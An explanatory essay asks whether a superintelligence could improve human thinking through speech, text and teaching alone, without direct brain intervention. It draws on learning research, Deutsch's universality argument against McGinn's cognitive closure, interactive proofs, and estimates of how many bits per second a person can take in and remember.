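# Could a superintelligence improve human thinking by communication alone?

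## What would count as an improvement

Cognitive enhancement means making people better at thinking, learning or remembering than they would otherwise be. Many of the ambitious proposals for it rely on direct neural intervention, which changes the brain by implants, electrical or magnetic stimulation, drugs, surgery or genetic editing. A superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might instead improve human thinking by communication alone. It would reach people only through their ordinary senses, using speech, text, images and interactive teaching, including guided practice and argument. No one has tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from classrooms, psychology and neuroscience laboratories, and people who have learned from machines that outdo them in a single field.

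The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in much the same sense in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and included "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the things at which such a machine would be far ahead of people. Teaching and persuasion depend on social skills, so a machine like this would, almost by definition, be a better teacher than any person. The open questions are how much better teaching can get and how much a human learner can take from it.

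In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a lower bar for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a system would make a good, tireless tutor, but poor results from it would be little evidence of what a much stronger teacher could do.

### Routes into the brain

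All learning changes the brain physically, including learning through communication alone. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, point out that education often produces more permanent neurological changes than drugs do, and that learning to read alters how the brain processes language. Even a passing remark has a physical effect because, as *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* notes, the brain can't process speech without a change in its neural signalling.

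So the useful distinction is between routes into the brain. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) quotes at length a passage in which the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel draw this distinction. Indirect interventions are stimuli that reach a person through the senses and then pass through the person's psychology. They include all conscious communication, as well as sensory stimuli that the person never consciously notices. Direct interventions reach the brain by some other path. Bublitz adds in *Why Means Matter* that the distinction concerns causal pathways and doesn't require a theory of a mind separate from the brain.

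Coffee, for example, is a direct intervention even though the drinker tastes it, because the caffeine increases alertness through the bloodstream and would do the same in a tasteless pill. A lecture on how to stay alert is an indirect intervention.

Bublitz and Merkel wanted the line for a legal purpose. People can usually weigh up what they hear and reject it, but they can't do that with a drug or an electric current, so Bublitz concludes that the law should treat the two kinds of influence differently. Several philosophers disagree. Ligthart reports Neil Levy's view that indirect influences also often bypass a person's judgement, and that they have caused far more harm and injustice overall. The two sides dispute how much the line matters morally, but they can agree on where it falls. For a claim about improving people's thinking, the line limits the means the machine can use. Whatever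 it sends has to arrive through the senses, and the learner's own brain has to do the rest.

### Borderline cases

In the oddest case, flickering light sped up learning. In *Learning at your brain's rhythm*, Michael, Santamaria Covarrubias and colleagues (2022) used scalp electrodes to find each participant's alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second. Four groups of 20 people then trained on a hard visual task, deciding whether a cloud of dots concealed a radial or a circular pattern. Before each attempt, a white square flashed 15 times. The group that learned fastest saw flashes at their own alpha rhythm, then the pattern at the trough of the wave the flashes induced. Two other groups, one with the flicker one cycle per second off their rhythm and one shown the pattern at the peak of the wave, learned no faster than a control group that saw irregular flashes. The next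 day, everyone did the task without flicker. They had kept what they had learned, but the groups no longer differed reliably in how fast they improved.

The light came in through the eyes and the electrodes only recorded, so this counts as communication alone, though it is an odd case because the flicker carries no message. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* describes a similar case from the work of the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which the sight of a certain colour sets off "some brute subconscious process" that weakens aggressive impulses. Douglas classes that influence as perceptual, and flicker belongs in the same class. But results like these concern one visual task, and we can't infer from them what a machine could achieve by explaining things well.

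Feedback from a brain scanner is harder to classify. In closed-loop neurofeedback, a computer reads a person's brain activity as it happens and adjusts what the person sees in order to steer that activity towards a target. The display can be as simple as a picture of a thermometer showing how close the person is to the target (*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, 2026). In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain*, Iordan and colleagues (2024) used this method to teach people new categories of visual objects without their awareness. Afterwards, the participants' behaviour and brain activity both showed a bias for the trained categories but not for the control categories.

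Iordan and colleagues call this "direct sculpting" of brain activity. By Bublitz and Merkel's test it is indirect, because the scanner only measures brain activity and the participant learns from something on a screen. The John Templeton Foundation's *Sculpting minds from the neurons up* says that participants still have to rewire their brains through their own mental work.

Regulators classify these cases differently. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers any device that interacts with the nervous system, including headbands that only read brain waves. This approach has some merit, because a machine with a live brain scan has information about its pupil that no conversation would reveal, and it might not have the same success without the scanner. Scanner feedback still counts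 as communication alone, but anyone who relies on it should say so rather than credit the result to talk and text.

Glasses that display advice improve thinking by communication alone, if they improve it at all, because the advice reaches the wearer through the eyes, as a printed page does. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss early relatives of such glasses, including wearable computers and "remembrance agents", which are programs that monitor what the user is doing and bring up relevant files or old emails. It is unclear whether the wearer has improved, since someone who follows excellent advice all day may think exactly as before after taking the glasses off.

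### Three things people call improvement

A junior doctor who spends a year with a machine tutor may come to know more cardiology and read heart traces more accurately. That is a gain in knowledge and skill, which an examiner can check by testing her on traces with the machine off. She may also become quicker at learning things the tutor never covered, such as tax law or programming. That would suggest a gain in general ability, or *g*, the common factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Or she may simply diagnose better when the machine is advising her. In that case the doctor and machine perform well together, but only her unaided performance, meaning what she can do without the machine, will show whether she herself has changed.

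The best-known definition of cognitive enhancement comes from Bostrom and Sandberg, who describe it as amplifying or extending the "core capacities of the mind" by improving the systems that process information, whether inside or outside the head. These capacities are perception, attention, understanding and memory, along with the reasoning that uses them. Bostrom and Sandberg class the repair of a specific defect as therapy, not enhancement, though they concede that the boundary is often hard to find. Under their definition, an enhanced person can still have a worse memory than someone else.

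Education counts as enhancement on this definition, and is their "prime example", because it often aims to improve concentration, memory and critical thinking as well as to pass on information. They exclude gains that amount only to a narrow skill or to knowledge of one subject, so a course on filling in customs forms would not qualify. They class education, mental training and external devices as conventional methods, and methods such as drugs, gene therapy and implants as unconventional. A superintelligent tutor would be a conventional method, however unusual the tutor. The definition also covers external systems, so the advice glasses could qualify, although it is disputed whether a tool improves the person using it.

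Bostrom and Sandberg say that much of what pupils learn in school is "mental software": methods of calculation, categories, and ways of attacking familiar kinds of problems. This crystallised intelligence can dramatically improve performance within its own field. They think fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, is harder to raise.

The value of an enhancement depends on how many tasks it helps with, as well as how much it helps. In the method of loci, a person memorises a list by imagining a walk through a building and leaving a vivid object at each stop to stand for an item. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, report that such techniques can improve performance on particular memorisation tasks by 1,000% or more. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the techniques work best on meaningless material, such as strings of digits, and do not seem to help with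 complex everyday activities. Drugs typically improve performance on some laboratory test by 10 to 20%, but a drug that helps working memory (the few items a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once) may help a little with every task that uses it.

Some skills apply so widely that they blur the line between a specific skill and general ability. A person who learns probability will reason better about medicine, money and the news, and may do so for life, without any change in *g*. Writing and arithmetic are older examples. A superintelligence might make people think a good deal better by teaching them such skills, even if general ability turned out to be fixed.

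### Measuring a gain

Researchers compare gains by means of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that 100 pupils have ordinary lessons on fractions and then average 60 points on a test, with an SD of 10. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of these pupils fall between 50 and 70. Another 100 pupils learn from a machine and average 65. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the SD:

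(65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5

The average pupil in the machine-taught group did better than about 69% of the ordinary class. If that group had averaged 70, the effect size would have been 1, and its average pupil would have done better than about 84% of the ordinary class.

Transfer is improvement on tasks that the pupils didn't practise. If the same pupils also do better on percentages, that is near transfer, while doing better on logic puzzles or at following an argument in a history book is far transfer. A rise in general ability should produce far transfer.

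Test designers usually set the average IQ score at 100 and the SD at 15, so half an SD is 7.5 points. But IQ scores are an imperfect estimate of general ability, as Bostrom and Roache note. Coaching someone in the types of puzzle that IQ tests use can raise their score without making them better at anything else. Something similar may have happened to whole populations. Average scores in most Western countries rose by about 2.5 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and Bostrom and Sandberg judge that this mostly reflects a change in which forms of intelligence people develop, with little rise in general fluid intelligence.

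Effect sizes also mislead when the comparison group changes. Five points are half an SD in the example above but a full SD in a selective class where the SD is 5.

### How large a gain

The gains claimed for a superintelligent teacher vary widely. A modest gain is less than one standard deviation. A large gain would make a novice an expert within months in a field where that normally takes years. A radical gain would make people better thinkers than the best humans so far.

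These sizes mean little without saying what has improved. An adult who takes up Portuguese will soon be several SDs ahead of beginners who have had no lessons, but that is not a revolution in human thinking. A gain of one SD in general ability, or 15 IQ points, would show in nearly everything the person tried to learn. A goal such as raising people to 7 SD above average implies a radical claim about general ability, and evidence that pupils learn algebra faster does not come close to supporting it.

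Even a radical improvement in a person's work is easy to achieve while they can still use the superintelligence. They could copy out its proof of a theorem that no mathematician in history could have proved, without understanding a line of it.

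## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Someone who copied out that proof might still come to understand it, if the superintelligence explained it well enough. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this holds for every explanation and, brain damage aside, for every person. The astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Colin McGinn think some truths may be permanently beyond human understanding. If such truths exist, even a perfect teacher could not teach them to us.

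### The argument that there is no ceiling

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any other being can understand. He argued for this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and went through the reasoning again with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022). It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
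2. Hardware can therefore limit a person's thinking in only two ways, through speed and through memory.
3. People can extend both. Paper holds what doesn't fit in the head, and computers do the steps that would take too long.
4. Brains have no special ingredient beyond this. If one part of the brain supplied mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals could do its job, so that part is just more computer.
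5. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and no more powerful method exists.

So, given time and interest, anyone could learn any explanation that a superintelligence could offer.

The first step goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, looks it up in a table of rules, writes a new symbol and moves along the tape. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other, if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. They only have to keep their place in the rules and look at one symbol, so a small working memory doesn't restrict what they can eventually compute. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with the investor Naval (2024), Deutsch said that aliens could have faster computers with more memory,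 "but that's it".

This is sound, but it only concerns what a person could compute, and people can carry out a computation without understanding what it is about. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a story about a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step. Deutsch defends it in *David Deutsch*, an earlier interview with Naval (2023), by arguing that anyone who assumes a more powerful way of creating knowledge than ours is invoking the supernatural. This seems too strong. A mind that could hold a thousand ideas at once and see how they fit together would be natural, and some explanations might make sense only to a mind like that. Deutsch could reply that this is only a matter of memory, but writing the thousand ideas on paper doesn't let a person think about them all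 at once.

He admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view. His stronger argument is that anyone who declares a problem insoluble should explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable propositions by proving that a given set of rules can never settle them. No one has a comparably strong argument that a scientific idea is beyond human understanding.

A superintelligence that could only communicate couldn't use one of Deutsch's remedies, adding hardware to the brain, but the learner would still have paper, screens and computers. Deutsch also thinks a teacher can't simply put an idea into someone's mind. "Learning has to be a creative act in the mind of the recipient," he said in another conversation with Naval, *The Deutsch Files III* (2024). If so, learners have to rebuild every explanation themselves, only as fast as their brains allow.

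### Why many adults fail simple tasks

Patel objected that many people can't learn even simple things. He said that 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level in the National Adult Literacy Survey and couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing if they wanted to.

Deutsch replied that if a quarter of the population has the problem, it is "definitely" software, by which he means everything a person has learned, including habits of thought. He accepts that brain damage stops some people from learning such things. To learn something, a person has to want to, and their existing ideas have to be ready for it. His example was Brett Hall, a populariser of his work, who would like to speak Mandarin. In Deutsch's view, nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but he will never want it enough to learn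 it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Similarly, people who can't read a licence might have to absorb a good deal of an unfamiliar culture before they could start on quantum computing, but he thinks they could do it.

Patel still found it mysterious that people would choose to score badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs, and he pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that such twins might share some unidentified trait that leads adults to treat them alike. Patel replied that parents would then have to respond reliably to something researchers can't find.

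The literacy figures are weaker evidence than Patel made them sound. *Adult Literacy in America*, the survey's 1993 report, says that many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip, and that a quarter of the group were immigrants who may have been just learning English. Both findings fit Deutsch's explanation quite well.

But Deutsch can blame any failure to learn on a lack of interest or preparation, so a teacher can't use his view to predict what a particular pupil will learn in a particular year. On his view, someone who needed 200 years of preparation to understand quantum computing would count as able to understand it, despite dying long before then. According to the podcast *Episode 53*, Hall goes further than the universality argument and says that everyone has an equal capacity to learn. That doesn't follow from universality, because two computers can run exactly the same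 programs even if one is a thousand times faster.

### Chimpanzees and closed minds

Rees suspects that some truths are beyond people, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. John Horgan quotes him in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* as writing that there could be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". Horgan agrees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. In a later Scientific American piece, *Is science infinite?*, he quotes Rees's guess that we may meet the limit first in very complex systems, such as our own brains.

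The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) identified a weakness in the comparison with monkeys in *The Brain and its Boundaries*. A monkey can't understand either the questions or the answers about electrons, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People can at least ask about what puzzles them.

Language may also account for much of the gap between chimpanzees and people. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay that its author labels "free speculation", explores the possibility that humans are only somewhat cleverer than other primates, and that the rest of the gap comes from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. A jump like that might happen only once. A superintelligence that relied on communication would be teaching people who already have language and mathematics, whereas a chimpanzee can't take in an explanation of quantum theory in any language. This doesn't show that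 language is enough for everything, though. Readers of the essay pointed out that machines could pass on knowledge far better than people do, for instance by copying a whole mind.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the ways it forms concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. He asks us to imagine a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could notice that tables are solid and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so physics would always mystify it. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that we similarly can't form the concept of that property. Reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), the philosopher Jerry Fodor describes the trouble as being either not smart enough or "smart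 in the wrong way".

If a mind is incapable of grasping an idea, talking to it won't help. McGinn cites John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who compared explaining what solidity ultimately is to curing a man's blindness by talking to him. But Locke also concluded that the true science of matter was beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong about that.

Dennett wanted an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but can't understand the answer. McGinn's paper mentions children, who are often in that position for a while, and compares us to five-year-olds faced with relativity. Some of those children will understand relativity at twenty, but by then their brains will have matured and they will have had fifteen years of teaching, so the example doesn't settle what teaching could do for an adult.

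Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that creatures who evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Our biology has hardly changed since then, yet we have the theory, thanks to mathematics, instruments and the pooling of work among many people. Boudry and colleagues argue that to show an idea is closed to us, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of such aids could bring us any closer to it. No one could meet that standard in practice, but the lack of proof that an idea is closed to us doesn't show that we can understand it. McGinn's weaker claim that some truths *may* be closed to us therefore survives, though he hasn't shown that any particular one is.

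### When a limit of quantity becomes a limit of kind

Deutsch accepts some limits that set a firmer ceiling. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He treats this as a shortage of time, not of understanding, but the difference may not matter much to a person who has only a lifetime to learn.

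We can prove that this ceiling exists. A person can read only so many words in a lifetime, and only finitely many proofs are that short. Since mathematics has infinitely many theorems, some must have no proof short enough for anyone to read, however clever the teacher. At 250 words a minute, a proof of ten billion words would take 76 years to read without sleeping. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) adds that a problem may become insoluble if people need its solution to preserve the conditions that let them keep working.

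Reading every step of a long proof isn't enough to understand it, because the reader has to see how the steps fit together. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026), a work on the logic of knowledge, makes the related point that grasping a statement uses up attention and memory, so a person might be able to grasp each of two statements but not both joined together. Notes let a reader go back to any step, but the reader still has to hold enough of the proof in mind at once.

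A good teacher can reduce how much a learner has to hold in mind. Good notation can too. Long division, for example, is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. Boudry and colleagues describe how analogies build on each other: Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system to explain the atom. They expect human understanding to slow gradually rather than stop abruptly, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

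I think that is the better picture for most of science, but it is a guess about which truths matter. The counting argument guarantees that some theorems are too long for us, but leaves open whether they include anything a physicist or a doctor would want to know.

### Convincing someone who can't compute the answer

A superintelligence could convince people of many things they could never work out for themselves. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls, one red and one green, which look identical to her. A friend says they are different colours. To test him, she puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

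If the balls differ, he gets it right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference.

In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a "prover" with unlimited computing power tries to convince a "checker" that has only a modest amount of time and can make random choices. The prover must be able to convince the checker of every true "yes" and have almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the yes-or-no problems with such proofs (the class IP) are exactly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE.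 One problem in this class is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, when the board can be any size.

The method he built on, by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, is easiest to see with a counting problem. Suppose that 100 on/off switches control a lamp through a known circuit, and the prover says exactly how many settings turn the lamp on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, roughly 10³⁰, so the checker can't try them all. The exchange goes as follows:

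1. Both sides turn the circuit into algebra, with 1 for on and 0 for off. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. This gives a polynomial that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The prover's count is the sum of this polynomial over all the settings.
2. The prover adds up over the last 99 switches and sends what is left, a short polynomial h(X) in the first switch alone. The checker makes sure that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed count.
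3. The checker picks a random number r, which needn't be 0 or 1, and asks the prover to justify the value h(r) in the same way, using the second switch.
4. After 100 rounds every switch has a random number in its place. The checker works out the original polynomial at that single point and compares the result with the prover's last answer.

A prover who gives a wrong count has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one wouldn't add up to that count. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the checker picks r from a huge range, the false polynomial will almost certainly give a false value at r, which the prover then has to defend in the next round. If the prover is still defending a false value at the last step, the checker can detect it by calculating the answer directly. With degree 3 and a range of more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (both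 sides do their arithmetic modulo a large prime), a lying prover's chance of getting through all 100 rounds is less than 300 in 2¹⁰⁰.

This result holds however much cleverer the prover is, but it has limits in practice. A real superintelligence would have to find the answer before it could prove it. The question also needs an exact mathematical form, which "will this medicine be safe?" doesn't have. And only problems in PSPACE have interactive proofs of this kind, even with an all-powerful prover.

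### Being convinced and understanding

The colour-blind woman now has an excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, but if someone hands her a third ball, she can't say which of the two it matches without asking her friend again. Likewise, the checker with the lamp has learned the right count for one circuit, but that doesn't help with the next. Someone who understands an answer can say why it is true, use it in a new case and notice when someone else gets it wrong. A person can be convinced without being able to do any of this, as happens with AI-written proofs that few people understand.

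Understanding also comes in degrees. Boudry and colleagues distinguish having an accurate theory from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate the number of edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but they probably can't picture one. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. An expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating it, and may sense that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. Boudry and colleagues think that even experienced physicists may never fully grasp the subject intuitively, although they keep improving.

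The arguments about what is possible in principle don't establish how fast a superintelligent teacher could move people along that path. Suppose someone studies for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years, or 80,000 hours. If a theory would take them 800,000 hours to understand from the best explanations we have now, the machine would need to make learning it ten times as fast. It could look for a shorter explanation, or for a way to help the person absorb the same explanation more quickly. How much either could speed up learning depends on facts about people that we have to measure.

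## How much a person can take in

One of those facts is how fast information can enter a person's memory, which researchers measure in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the possibilities, 20 answers can single out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use this game to make a first estimate of the speed of thought. A player who thinks of one of a million possible things in a few seconds has produced 20 bits in that time, a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

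Surprising news carries more information than expected news. If an event had probability p, learning that it happened gives −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and about 10 bits for a 1-in-1,000 event. The letter after a "q" in English text gives almost no information, because the reader already expects a "u".

### From the eye to memory

The senses take in far more than people use. Researchers measure how much a light-sensitive cell transmits by showing it the same pattern repeatedly, treating the variation between repeats as noise, and calculating how much information about the light the remaining signal carries. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, the type of cell that detects colour, transmits about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the 6 million cones in one eye. Most of this never leaves the eye. The optic nerve's roughly one million fibres together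 carry at most about 100 million bits per second, even under strong stimulation.

Speech is far slower. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an estimate of 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The rate is about the same from language to language because those spoken at more syllables per second carry less information in each syllable.

That estimate takes little account of context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, given roughly the last half-minute of talk. For example, "protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is easier to predict in a sentence about eating fish. Over about 55,000 stretches of 12 words, the average was 4 bits per word, or 13 bits per second. The figure fell from 39 to 13 because predictability was measured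 better, not because information is lost between speaker and listener. If people predict each other's words better than the model does, even 13 is too high. It is also an average for casual chat, in which more than a tenth of the words carry less than half a bit, so a teacher who cut out the filler could convey more information per second.

Zheng and Meister's best-known figure, 10 bits per second, is for deliberate behaviour. An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. Each word has about 5 characters, and each character carries only about 1 bit, since English letters are easy to guess from the ones before:

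2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers don't explain this result, because people also take in information slowly when they memorise it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied his cube for 5.5 seconds when he set a record in 2023, so he took in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to 5 bits per second.

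Ten bits per second is only a rough figure, though. Zheng and Meister themselves list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured how fast people can select what deserves their conscious attention, and got only 3 to 4. The eye takes in information more than ten million times faster than even the highest of these rates. A student would therefore take in little more from a superintelligence that filled her whole field of view with detail than from one that showed her a clear diagram.

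People remember even less than they take in. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which pick up even vague memories (Merkle, 1988, *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*). To allow for lucky guesses, Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

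As a simplified example, suppose people watch a 10-second film clip and then answer 40 true-or-false questions about it. People who missed the clip get 20 right by guessing, and the viewers get 30. The viewers probably remembered 20 answers and guessed the other 20, getting half of those right. Twenty true-or-false answers are 20 bits, so they stored 2 bits for each second of film.

Landauer found that people took in very nearly 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Merkle thinks this estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

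### Unconscious movement

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar describe them as arguing that movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

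A rough estimate by Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, supports him. If 14 major groups of joints can each take only 10 positions (3.3 bits) and are recorded 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This is too high to the extent that joints move together predictably, but it also leaves out the fingers and most of the body's finer movements.

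The objection matters for a violinist or a surgeon. Their teacher's advice may arrive at 10 bits per second, but during practice they also learn from sensations in their muscles and skin, which carry much more information. Landauer's figure doesn't cover this either, since he didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The objection matters much less for someone learning economics. Sauerbrei himself called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

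A superintelligence might try to teach ideas by an unconscious route with a higher capacity. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which reorganised part of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so learning this perfectly gave them log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over weeks. Richer material than this one simple fact about their surroundings might give a larger number. But Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how large amounts of information could enter the brain without passing through perception.

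### A year of lessons

Suppose that a superintelligence teaches someone for four hours a day for a year, or about 5.26 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, she takes in 52.6 million bits, or about 6.6 megabytes. At Landauer's 2 bits per second, she stores 1.3 megabytes, about the size of a photograph from a phone. Even the lower figure assumes that she forgets nothing after the first few days.

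At a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, she could read 21 million words in those hours, or about 200 long books. At 5 bits per word, about 20 of those books contain 1.3 megabytes of information.

If the teacher could get the learner to retain all 10 bits per second, the learner would store five times as much. That figure is rough because Landauer's estimate is rough, but it suggests that better retention alone would not give the tenfold speed-up that the 80,000-hour learner needed. The rest would have to come from a shorter explanation.

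A person's brain is unlikely to run out of storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that describing the strength of every connection in the brain would take about 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. The brain's usable capacity could be much smaller than that, because it may store information very inefficiently and not every combination of strengths would give a working brain. Even so, slow intake looks like a much tighter limit than storage.

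### Why a bit can be worth a lot or nothing

Bits measure how surprising a message is, not how useful it is. The record holder who memorised 1,467 random binary digits took in 1,467 bits and learned nothing about the world. In the 1960s, geologists came to accept that the Earth's surface consists of large plates that slowly move. That idea fits in a sentence of about 50 bits, but it gave them a single explanation for facts they already knew: the coasts of Africa and South America match, the same fossils turn up on both continents, and most earthquakes happen in narrow bands.

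A short message can convey a lot because the listener already knows most of the content. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that the speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a moment to say, but it brings to mind what the listener already knows about wheels, engines and traffic jams. A sentence about moving tectonic plates would explain little to a child who had never heard of fossils.

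Mathematicians compress ideas in a similar way, by giving a name to a long definition and then using the name in the next definition. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The study found that the length of a definition grows exponentially with the number of layers of definitions beneath it if every name is written out in full, but stays roughly constant if the names are kept. A mathematician can therefore say in one line what would otherwise take a vast amount of text, but only to someone who has spent years learning the names.

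The order in which information arrives also affects how much people remember. In an experiment by Bransford and Johnson, people recalled more of the ideas in a paragraph if they first got an organising principle, such as a picture of the main idea or a title that takes only a few seconds to read.

The yearly total therefore limits how many separate facts a teacher can deliver, but it is a much poorer guide to how far a pupil's thinking can improve. A superintelligence that knew exactly what its pupil believed could look for the sentence or example that would organize the most of those beliefs. No one knows how many such sentences remain to be found. Some subjects, such as the irregular verbs of a foreign language, may have very few because they consist largely of unconnected facts.

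### Working memory and chunks

A pupil also has to hold the parts of an idea in mind while she puts them together. Psychologists long put the limit of short-term memory at about seven unrelated items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* puts it lower, at about four chunks on average. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person remembers as a single item, so "FBI" is one chunk to most Americans but three to someone who doesn't know the agency.

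This limit is on the number of chunks, not the number of bits. The forum post *One Minute Every Moment* points out that seven random digits contain about 23 bits and seven random letters about 33, yet people can hold roughly the same number of each. Even if a teacher can't increase the number of chunks a pupil can hold, they can help the pupil put more into each one.

In the most famous demonstration, an experimenter read random digits at one per second to an undergraduate known as S.F., who had an average memory. S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He started at about seven digits. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) recounts that on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. The next day his score jumped by four standard deviations.

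S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later, he turned groups that couldn't be times into ages or dates. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he could repeat 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice.

Even in groups of four, 79 digits make 20 chunks, far too many to hold at once. Chase and Ericsson found that S.F. had also built a "retrieval structure" in long-term memory, a fixed framework that kept the groups in order. By the end of the study he could recall over 90% of the digits from a whole session, up from almost none at the start. But his span for random consonants was still about seven, so his practice with digits had not enlarged his working memory in general.

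The experimenters then tried to teach S.F.'s system to a second person, D.D. In *Skill and Working Memory* (1982), Chase and Ericsson report that D.D. reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, while S.F. had reached 82 in 264. This shows that one person can teach such a skill to another. It gives no sign that starting with a ready-made system saved D.D. practice, although two people are too few to tell us much. A superintelligence might design a better system, but the pupil would still have to practice it until they could use it quickly.

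Experts in more useful fields rely on chunks too. After looking at a position from a game for 5 to 10 seconds, chess masters can put nearly every piece back in place, while beginners manage three or four. When the pieces are placed randomly, the masters do badly too. Similarly, more experienced computer programmers recalled more lines of a simple program, but experience made almost no difference when the lines were scrambled. The most experienced recalled 18 lines of the real program and only 6 of the scrambled one.

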